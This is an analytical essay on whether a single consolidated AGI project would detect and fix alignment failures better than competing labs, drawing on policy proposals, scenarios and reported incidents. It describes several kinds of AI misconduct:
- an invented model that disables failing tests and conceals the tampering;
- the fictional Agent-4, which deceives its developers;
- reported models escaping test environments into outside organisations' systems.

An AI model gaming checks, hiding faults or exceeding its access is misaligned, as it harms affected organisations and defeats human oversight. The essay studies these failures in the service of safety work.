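# Would a single AGI project correct its errors better than several competing ones?

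## What consolidation and error correction mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at essentially all cognitive work, from programming and scientific research to drafting contracts and running a team. Several companies in the United States and China are competing to build it. Some people who write about AI policy favor a single project, partly because they think it could find and fix its mistakes more easily than several competing ones could. Others answer that a single project would have one set of blind spots and no outsiders able to see them. Who is right depends on the kind of mistake, what fixing it involves, and what the "single project" would actually be.

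The most capable AI models of late 2026 don't seem to meet the high bar for AGI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The six included the two models ranked highest on Epoch's capability index, but none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Faults that show and faults that hide

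An alignment failure occurs when an AI system has the skill to do what its developers intended, but training has led it to pursue other aims or follow other rules. A model that gets a calculation wrong because it can't do the arithmetic lacks a skill, so its error is not an alignment failure. Nor is the theft of a model, which is a security failure.

Developers train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely, rather than by writing down its aims line by line. The adjustment strengthens whatever earned the score, including tricks that the people who designed the scoring never thought of. Researchers call the use of such tricks reward hacking.

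Some of the resulting faults stay visible. If training makes a chatbot flatter its users, they notice and complain, and the developer can retrain it and see whether the complaints stop. If the developer waits a month, users get another month of flattery, but more evidence of the fault accumulates.

Other faults lead a model to hide them, so that it behaves well only where people look. A month's delay then brings little new evidence. Mostly, more people come to rely on the model and the developer collects more reassuring test results. This can happen without any deliberate plan by the model, because if outputs that look clean to a grader score better, training favours looking clean. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described something similar in OpenAI's flagship of November 2026, which was very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly,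 though that may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not an experimental result, but the mechanism is ordinary.

Late correction worries people because faults can stay hidden. Testing can reveal failures but can't prove that no serious ones remain, as Singh points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) doubts that developers can rely on trial and error at all once systems are more powerful than people, because losing control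 of such a system would be irreversible. If she is right, developers could not correct a fault that stayed hidden until then.

### Six steps and an invented example

Error correction means detecting a fault, reporting it, diagnosing it, repairing it, verifying the repair and, where needed, stopping work. An invented case shows how much can go wrong in this process.

Suppose a company trains a model to fix broken software. After each attempt, an automatic grader awards one point if the test log lists no failures and zero otherwise, but it never checks whether all the tests ran. On hard tasks, attempting a real fix works one time in five, so it earns an average of 0.2 points. Disabling the failing tests earns one point every time, so training makes the model do that more often.

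The company then notices a few crude cases and adds a filter, which catches a share *c* of the tampering and gives those attempts zero. Tampering now averages 1 − *c* points, which still beats honest work on hard jobs unless *c* is above 0.8. Tampering that the filter misses still earns the full point, so the company has unintentionally trained its model to conceal failed tests.

Someone now has to search for the tampering, which wouldn't be necessary if the fault were visible. Suppose the model tampers in one job out of 200. An engineer who reads 600 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case, if she recognises tampering whenever she sees it. If the tampering is concealed well enough that she recognises only one case in five, her chance drops to about 45%, and she would have to read about 3,000 transcripts to get back to 95%.

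Then she has to *report* it to someone with the authority to act. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the technical teams who work directly with models will be the first to know of a danger. She would make them report on a regular schedule, whenever a model shows a capability on a list fixed in advance, and each time "effective compute" (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. By her account, that factor was two in OpenAI's framework, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's. She also wants a dissent channel in which a surrogate speaks for the worried employee, who stays anonymous. Reports also need to arrive quickly. Her precedent is CRITIC, a message system that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. In the invented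 case, the report might also need to go outside the company, since other developers may be using the same kind of grader.

To *diagnose* the fault, the company must find its cause. This could be the grader, but it could also be something else, such as training data with thousands of examples of human programmers skipping awkward tests. The engineers can train small copies of the model, one with a corrected grader and one with cleaner data, and see whether one, both or neither stops tampering.

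The better *repair* is to have the grader run every test itself on a clean copy of the software, and to go back to a version of the model from before the trouble began. This costs more than penalising the cases she found, and it throws away weeks of training. But by the arithmetic above, penalising those cases could move the model on to subtler tampering.

To *verify* the repair, the company needs a check that wasn't used to make it. If the engineers trained the tampering away with one set of transcript searches, a clean result from the same searches is weak evidence, because the model was trained to pass them. Someone else should build a different trap. If it catches the model, the company has to return to diagnosis. If it doesn't, the result might go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power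 plants already have to make safety cases.

The company may also have to *stop*, possibly before it takes any of the other steps. It can hold back the release, pull the model out of internal use or halt the training of its successor. Halting the successor matters because models now help to build other models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems. A model that conceals failed tests could be doing so in the code that trains the next one. Anthropic now keeps a new frontier-advancing model away from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Such a delay gives a company more time for the earlier steps, but the company still has to carry them out.

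### What would count as one project

Consolidation means bringing frontier AI development under one owner with one chain of command, by merger, nationalization or treaty. The resulting organization is the single project. Rules that bind every large developer but leave each with its own owner are not consolidation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law of this kind, which would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. The G20 compact on AI that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude in 2027 would also bind the large developers without changing who owns them.

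Companies could merge, but competition law is the obvious obstacle. American companies have already faced antitrust challenges over much less than a merger. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 lawsuit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Without a change of policy, an outright merger would probably meet at least as much resistance.

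A government could take over instead, by buying the companies, seizing them, or using less direct means. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took up all the computing power that frontier training needs, it could in practice ban such training outside its own project, while the companies stayed nominally private. Whether the law allows this is disputed. The idea of a takeover has supporters. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for one, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has mused that AGI might be better as a government project, though according to SoylentNews he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* describes the US government's Genesis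 Mission as a platform for using AI in science, with Japan paying half of a $1 billion budget. It isn't a project of this kind, although it invites comparison with the wartime Manhattan Project.

Several governments could also build AGI together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers the comparison imperfect because frontier AI has military uses that particle physics mostly lacks. He prefers the model of the US-led F-35 fighter programme, in which allies get technology and contracts according to what they contribute. His version would include the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies, but exclude China, because he considers a joint project with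 China neither feasible nor desirable.

The strictest form of consolidation gives one body the exclusive right to train the largest models. Governments would have to define "largest", and could do so by the number of computing operations used in training. Belfield describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the usual threshold at which a training run attracts extra scrutiny. Everyone else would be barred from training runs above some such threshold. Chips could enforce the ban, for instance by blocking a large training run until every party to an agreement had approved it cryptographically. A merged company, a national project or an international project could hold the exclusive right, but a national project without it would be another competitor.

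"One project" can also mean a single project shared by allies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers merging only the Western efforts. That merger would end the rivalry between Western companies but not the one with China, which might weaken or intensify. Teams inside the merged project could also keep racing each other.

### Late 2026

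No single AGI project exists, and several owners in two rival countries correct their errors separately. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead from Google on a widely used index with 65 points, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. The index's publisher then ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta and China's Baidu released cheaper models in the same month. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese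 models. New developers also keep entering the field. Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 independent research labs that opened within two years and raised $23 billion between them. On 30 November Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each called for limits or a global pact on AI, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) counted no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first such appeal. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

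Merging the projects probably wouldn't affect every step of error correction equally, and the weakest step matters most. In the invented case, if detection succeeds 30% of the time and each of the next four steps succeeds 95% of the time, the fault reaches a verified repair about 24% of the time. Making those four later steps perfect would raise the figure only to 30%, whereas doubling the chance of detection would raise it to 49%. Real steps aren't independent, as this calculation assumes they are, but a project that was excellent at repair and poor at detection would still leave most of its hidden faults in place. The question is therefore which of the six steps would improve under one owner and which would get worse.

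## The case for one project

Supporters of a single project think it would do better at most of these steps. With no rival to fear, it could take its time and check its repairs properly. It could put the best safety researchers to work on one system, with access to every model, training record and past failure. If it had to stop, nobody else would benefit. Most well-known proposals rely on only some of these five grounds, and several rest mainly on reasons that have little to do with finding faults.

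### Delay without a rival

Suppose the company whose model tampers with software tests is two months ahead of its nearest competitor. Going back to an older version and retraining it with a better grader would take three months, which would leave the company a month behind. Penalising the cases its engineers have already found would take a week and keep the company ahead. The managers may know that this is the worse fix and choose it anyway, because a competitor could otherwise take their customers and perhaps build AGI first, with faults of its own.

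A single project wouldn't face that choice. A three-month delay would still make people wait longer for the model's benefits, but no competitor would overtake the project.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, he thinks that if several projects are close to building AI and the first to succeed will gain a lot, all of them may sacrifice safety to improve their chances of winning. He expects collaboration to make progress slower and safer, and to lead people to share more ideas about safety. He supports his argument with a simple formal model of racing teams. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the same guide, doubts that the model fits reality well, partly because companies may invest in safety out of self-interest.

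Bostrom also points out that a project can race against a rival that doesn't exist. The Allies probably built the atomic bomb faster because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. A single AGI project would therefore avoid racing only if the people running it knew they had no rivals.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help bring this about. It was worried about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it committed to stop competing with any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The commitment rests on the first two grounds, the absence of a race and the time this frees. But the Charter doesn't explain who would judge whether the other project was safety-conscious, or why the remaining companies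 would slow down once OpenAI had joined one of its competitors.

OpenAI may be less committed to the idea than it was. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause more loosely, as helping others to advance safety instead of racing them. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, leaves it out. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside, but Altman does not withdraw the promise. He does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment problems before it goes further. That would be cooperation between separate owners, though, and his first principle is to resist the concentration of power.

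The extra months matter because some research has to be done in sequence, with each step waiting for the last. Suppose one round of repair takes nine weeks, with six to retrain the model and three to build and run a new trap. Each round has a one in three chance of producing a real repair, and the trap reliably shows whether it has. A company with ten weeks to spare gets one round and a 33% chance of success. A project with a year gets five rounds and a chance of about 87%. More computing power might speed up the retraining, but more engineers mostly wouldn't.

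Extra time may be most valuable late in development. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, partly to create "breathing space", the ability to slow down while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. On this view, being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. One reason, given in a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, is that far more labour will go into safety once AI systems can do the research. A month after that point should therefore allow more safety work than a month before it.

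This plan would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so it isn't slower overall. Its author would gladly accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over the final stage. The project would move quickly to the dangerous part and then slow down. AI systems would help with the research, though they might have the same faults the project was looking for. The author thinks people could control such systems, or simply pay them, as long as they were only around human level.

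### Experts and records in one place

Five companies might each employ ten people who are good at finding hidden faults. If the companies merged and built one model, all fifty would check it, instead of ten checking each company's model.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a computing threshold. They expect its exclusive resources, reputation and funding to attract the best researchers. *Taking control* (2023) also proposes MAGIC, which would hire from around the world and work without getting locked into a race.

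*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), shows what researchers could do together. The leading American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that is secretly working against it. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise. They isolate older copies of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its research. Every copy claims that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. But the researchers know the field well enough to ask follow-up questions, and the copies contradict each other, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

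This scenario is fiction, presented as a forecast and explicitly not as a recommendation, so it can't show that the method would work. It is also a slightly awkward example for supporters of a merger, because the outsiders arrive in October 2027, a month before OpenBrain absorbs its American rivals. They help partly by reducing groupthink, and a merger years earlier might have left fewer outsiders to call.

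Hausenloy and colleagues similarly concede that a diversity of approaches and research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a centralised effort. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, and accept that this would make security and control harder. The network would also involve less pooling than a single project.

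A project that owned every frontier model could also compare them. The engineer might find an existing model trained with the same grader but on different data, and get a first answer about the tampering that afternoon, without having to train small copies of the model. She might also learn from an old incident file that another team had already tried her repair and that it had failed.

Detection could improve as well. Suppose four companies have models with the same well-concealed fault, and each runs a search with a 45% chance of finding it. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 91%. With separate owners, perhaps only the company that finds the fault would repair it, whereas a single owner could repair all four models. But separate companies could get the same benefit by reporting faults to each other. If all four searches miss the same cases, the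 chance falls towards 45%, whoever owns the models.

This is perhaps the most direct link between consolidation and error correction, yet the proposals say little about it. Bostrom comes closest with his point about sharing ideas for safety. In *AI 2027*, every member of the committee that oversees the merged project can read the logs of all interactions with the models, but the purpose is to stop members from using AI to plot against each other. MAGIC's scientists would work in compartments, under non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. These security rules would hinder sharing, and might prevent any researcher from comparing the records even if they were all kept in one building.

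### A halt that no competitor exploits

Before the slowdown in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 until the team can run more tests. The managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind.

Supporters of a single project most want to avoid a situation in which halting to fix a fault lets a rival take the lead. Suppose an undetected fault would do 100 units of harm, and halting would prevent that harm but do 30 units of harm by giving a rival the lead. Halting is then worthwhile only if the fault is at least 30% likely. If there is no rival and halting does 3 units of harm, a 3% chance is enough. Hidden faults tend to produce weak evidence, so a project that can justify acting on weak evidence has an advantage.

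MAGIC would go further and stop building even without evidence of a fault. It would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and only then expand them slowly. If it couldn't prove them safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs. Governments would have banned large training runs everywhere else, so nobody could use the wait to get ahead. Hausenloy and colleagues admit they lack substantial evidence for safer designs of this kind, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

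The ban would also become less effective if its computing threshold stayed fixed, because better algorithms let smaller training runs produce equally capable models. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the threshold over time. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train today would take about an eighth of that in three years. The longer MAGIC halted, the further governments would have to lower the threshold for everyone else.

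In Forethought's proposal, more than one government could stop the project. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. However, the switches are meant for a case where the United States tries to seize the project, and using one against a faulty model would be drastic.

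The draft treaty in Forethought's newsletter would give the United States 52% of the vote on ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes, but the treaty doesn't list pausing training among them. The project would also follow a scaling policy, a set of rules for when to build more capable models, which would need a two-thirds majority too. Unless that policy required a pause, the United States could apparently refuse one by itself.

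Someone would also have to know when to stop the project. The first priority that Hastings-Woodhouse sets out for a US government project is to keep assessing how hard alignment is and whether the project is on track to solve it. Without such assessments, those with the authority to halt the project might not use it until a fault was obvious.

### Why pooling needs a slower schedule

Suppose that pooling the experts raises the chance of a real repair in each nine-week round from one in three to one in two. Ten weeks allow only one round, so pooling raises the chance of success from 33% to 50%. A year allows five rounds, which gives scattered experts an 87% chance of success and pooled experts about 97%.

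With other numbers, the experts' skill would matter more. If they could get nearly every repair right the first time, they would hardly need the year. But when a fault takes several attempts to fix, even excellent people can't do much with a schedule that allows only one. More time also helps only if the checks work. If the model has learned to get past the trap, all five rounds will give clean results and the fault will remain.

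The merger in *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain more computing power and researchers but no more time. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, compared with roughly 10% for China. Hundreds of alignment researchers then join the company. But OpenBrain has used up its lead by building a safer and less capable model, so its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is now level with it.

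OpenBrain, now a merged project, slowly pulls ahead again, and by April 2028 it has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in every field. AIs have written most of the tests and most of the safety case. Some of the researchers beg for more time. They don't get it, because although the project has more experts and far more computing power than any rival, DeepCent is still close behind. The model turns out to be aligned, but AI 2027 says that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

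Even a worldwide monopoly might rush. Members of Forethought's proposed project would invest in it and receive a share of the profits. The author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, on current trends. Governments that had paid for such a run would presumably want a return soon, whether or not the project had a rival.

### Other reasons for wanting one project

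In *AI 2027*, the president merges the American companies to protect the country's lead over China, not to improve error correction. The alignment team had already caught Agent-4 before the merger.

Other writers care about alignment but have other goals too. Hausenloy and colleagues want to keep dangerous models from leaking or being misused, and to share the benefits among all signatory countries. Bostrom argues that collaboration would also help avoid conflict between rival projects and distribute the gains more fairly. Forethought expects most of the gains to come from a monopoly on AGI and from safeguards against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly would make it easier to slow down, protect models from theft, and ban some dangerous uses.

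Some of these aims conflict with finding faults. Bostrom thinks an international project might need to be almost completely isolated from the world, which would help keep its work secret but would also keep out people who might notice its mistakes. A project built to preserve a national lead has a reason to keep hurrying. Supporters of a single project would have to write error correction into its rules, and accept some loss of secrecy or speed, because its creators might not otherwise use its advantages for that purpose.

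The Forethought proposal's author has become more hesitant about it since writing it. One reason is that the author now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software will speed up progress less than feared, so developers might have enough time even with rivals. Brundage made a related point about Bostrom's plan, that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if building AGI is a long, incremental process.

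The other reason is that ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment. If customers abandon a model that fakes its test results, a company that fixes the problem gains from the competition, and a monopoly wouldn't face that pressure. But customers can't punish faked results that they don't notice.

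## The case against: one project, one set of blind spots

Opponents of a single project worry that it would be bad at detecting its own errors, because everyone checking the work would share the same methods, assumptions, data and incentives.

Every engineer in the invented company might have learned that a test log with no failures means the software works. Fifty of them could then read the same transcripts and miss the tampering, while a newcomer who habitually counts how many tests ran would soon catch it. Correlated errors are mistakes that several checkers make for the same reason. Groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts, can make these errors worse, but people can share a blind spot without it.

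Opponents of a merger can grant that competing projects duplicate a lot of work. They think the duplication is worthwhile because it produces experts who learned the job elsewhere, use different tools and benefit from proving the first team wrong.

### A few dozen judges

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a related argument in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects the first developer of AGI to keep it secret for some months, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up, and a government shutdown. They would also need fewer people, since AGI could do much of the research. Only a few teams, the leadership, and the security staff would know what the newest systems could do.

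That would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the systems were aligned. An equally small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the White House would be involved, partly because a president who already knew about the project would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor. But the project would hesitate to bring in many outside experts, since any could leak.

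Kokotajlo worries most about faults that a system tries to hide or protect. He thinks a hurried project should expect at least a few of these, and that even one could be catastrophic once AI systems are broadly more capable than people and have enough access. The small group in charge would have to decide, for instance, whether a model that had behaved well so far was only pretending. It might also have to decide whether to spend time and money on a redesign that would make the model's thoughts easier to monitor but would also make the model weaker. Its members would want to believe that the methods they had approved were sound. Kokotajlo predicts that they would most likely end up with misaligned superhuman AI and think it was aligned.

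Kokotajlo used to think that openness was more dangerous than secrecy, because it would set off an intense race that someone careless or power-hungry might win. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while the project's leaders were hiding it from Congress. He also says that he hadn't taken the concentration of power seriously enough, and that he had treated publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, as the only alternative to secrecy.

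He now favours a compromise in which the weights stay secret. Companies would publish what their best internal models can do, keep a public safety case up to date, and let employees criticise it without getting permission. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. He expects this to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety cases and the search for misalignment. He doesn't show how he reached this guess, but going from a few dozen people to 10,000 would be an increase of a few hundred times. Most of the 10,000 would presumably know less about the model than the insiders, and many would only work on it part-time. The same small group would still make the decisions, as he admits, though more people could argue with it.

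Some readers who commented on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought its plan would leak too much. They said published results could point competitors to the right line of research and help them raise money, and competitors could train their models on the outputs. One reader asked how Kokotajlo would prevent misuse. Another answered that 10,000 monitored researchers are a much smaller risk than the general public, especially if people audit a sample of their transcripts.

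The objection about competitors is much weaker if there are no competitors. A worldwide project with the exclusive right to train large models could therefore be more open than a company in a race, although a merged Western project would still have to worry about China. Kokotajlo's argument is also about secrecy rather than the number of projects. A secretive company with four rivals would have the same few dozen judges. The argument counts against consolidation only if a merged project would be more secretive or have fewer competent critics outside it.

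### Critics who become colleagues

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, argue that a single project would have fewer critics. A merger leaves fewer organisations with both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Most people outside competing companies lack one or the other. Customers would like to know if a model fakes its test results, but few can tell. Academics may have the skill, but they usually can't see the training data. Employees have the skill and access, but may lose their jobs or the value of their shares if they speak up. A competitor's researchers build similar systems and know where these tend to fail, and their employer benefits if customers lose faith in the other company's model.

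After a merger, those researchers would know as much as before, but they would share an employer with the people whose work they had been criticising. Forethought also considers the possibility that someone inside a project secretly trains its models to be loyal to that person. This would probably be easier to hide with fewer independent experts around. A single project could adopt strong transparency rules to make up for this. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the project could drop such rules more easily, because they would be a policy choice that it didn't need to survive competition.

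They think it is very unclear whether centralising Western development would be good or bad, but they lean against it, mainly because it would concentrate power.

An episode from July 2026 shows one way a rival can help a developer find its own errors. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor that ran the test environment had known that the models could reach the internet, and the two victims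 that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

OpenAI hadn't examined Anthropic's models, so this wasn't quite the scrutiny that Hadshar and Davidson have in mind. But by publishing a failure of its own, OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look for something it could have found three months earlier. A single owner could have searched every model's records after the first incident, without waiting for anyone to publish. However, the first incident would have had to happen to that owner, and someone there would have had to think of the search.

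*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, argues that one organisation typically puts fewer resources into red-teaming than a whole field of competing developers does. Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, and having less of it would make it easier for an AI system to deceive.

The post gives no figures, and the comparison depends on whether one counts total spending on testing or spending per model. If five companies each spent $10 million and a merged project spent $30 million, the merged project would spend less in total but three times as much on its one model. The post's stronger point is that members of the public often find problems that internal and hired testers missed, because so many of them try such odd things. A single project would get that help too if it released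 its models widely, but without competitors it would have less commercial reason to do so.

### Why more checkers hardly help

A short formula gives an idea of how much a shared blind spot costs. Let *k* checkers examine the same model, and let each of them miss a certain fault with probability *m*. With probability *c* they all share one blind spot, which makes them act like a single checker, so that either all of them miss the fault or none of them do. Otherwise they miss it independently of each other. (This *c* has nothing to do with the filter in the invented example.) The chance that all of them miss the fault is

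*c*·*m* + (1 − *c*)·*m*<sup>*k*</sup>

If each checker misses three faults in ten, so that *m* = 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Checkers (*k*) | All miss, *c* = 0 | All miss, *c* = 0.1 | All miss, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 15.4% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 3.0% | 15.0% |

Four independent checkers miss fewer than one fault in a hundred. If there is an even chance that they share a blind spot, they miss about 15 in a hundred, and adding four more hardly changes that. Hiring shrinks only the second term of the formula, because the first, *c*·*m*, doesn't depend on *k*, the number of checkers. With *c* at 0.5, the project can't get its miss rate below 15% however many people it employs.

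The reason is that as clean results accumulate, they become weaker evidence about the model and stronger evidence about the people checking it. Once four checkers with *c* at 0.5 have all missed a fault, they almost certainly share a blind spot, and a fifth checker of the same kind would miss it about 98% of the time. An equally skilled outsider whose mistakes were unrelated to theirs would miss it only 30% of the time, so adding one would cut the overall chance of a miss from 15.4% to 4.6%. Kokotajlo's extra brainpower would therefore help mainly because the new people might look differently, and even ten times as many people would add very little if they all looked in the same way.

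The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they do so 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing. Even a *c* of 0.01 would put the chance of joint failure at 0.1%, ten million times the independent figure.

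The formula overstates the benefit of separate companies because it counts four companies as four checkers, which is right only if all of them can examine the same model. Normally a company's rivals can examine its model only after release. Before then, only its own staff and anyone they invite can check it, whether or not the companies merge. Kokotajlo's proposal for outside access would change this.

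It also assumes that one person raising an alarm is enough, but that depends on how the project treats that person. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 AI models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right. A project that treats a lone dissenter as outvoted could likewise ship a faulty model even though someone on its staff had seen the fault.

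### Today's companies share blind spots too

Supporters of a single project can answer that *c* isn't zero now. The leading developers train their models in similar ways on much of the same public text. They hire from each other, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If they already share most of their blind spots, a merger wouldn't reduce their independence much.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, covering 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had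 built them.

Having the same developer made surprisingly little difference. With accuracy and some other features held fixed, it raised agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. This suggests that errors are only slightly more independent when models come from different companies. But when Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from their own company. A project that used only its own AI graders would have that problem with every model it built.

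These percentages don't estimate *c*, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong, and exam questions are very different from concealed tampering. A smaller comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed six of 46 hard science questions, and the wrong answers shared by the two companies' models tended to be confident. But the sample is tiny, and some of the questions may have been faulty.

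The incidents of July 2026 are more directly relevant. Irregular, the contractor behind Anthropic's test environment, had roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* On 29 July, two days after Anthropic told Irregular about its findings, Irregular notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from a misconfigured test. (This was separate from the Hugging Face break-in.) Meta then confirmed a case of its own. An Irregular spokesperson called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). So three competitors with separate owners, managers and safety teams had the same flaw in their testing because they had all hired the same small company. Irregular wouldn't say whether other clients were affected.

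Separate owners can reduce this kind of dependence without merging. For example, they could use different contractors, or follow SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* and make sure a contractor can tell them later whether a faulty setup affected their tests. The episode also shows correlated companies correcting each other. OpenAI received notice of a different fault in its own tests eight days after its first disclosure.

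Shared methods would be harder to change. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Three cheap techniques had almost the same weaknesses. They train a model on human ratings, ratings by another AI, or supervision by a weaker AI, and five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. But the first two techniques are common in the industry, so if the analysis is right, safety teams at different companies may be relying on protections that would fail together.

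Whether a merger reduces the risk of missing a fault depends on how independent the checkers were beforehand. Suppose that pooling experts and records halves each checker's chance of missing a fault, from 0.3 to 0.15, but that working for one owner raises *c* to 0.5. Four checkers in the merged project would all miss the fault about 7.5% of the time. If *c* had been 0.1 before the merger, four separate checkers would all have missed it only 3.7% of the time, so the merger would have doubled the risk. If *c* had already been 0.3, they would all have missed it 9.6% of the time, so the merger would have reduced the risk. The merger makes no difference if *c* was about 0.23 beforehand. Nobody has measured *c* for hidden alignment failures, so it isn't known whether the present companies are above or below that value.

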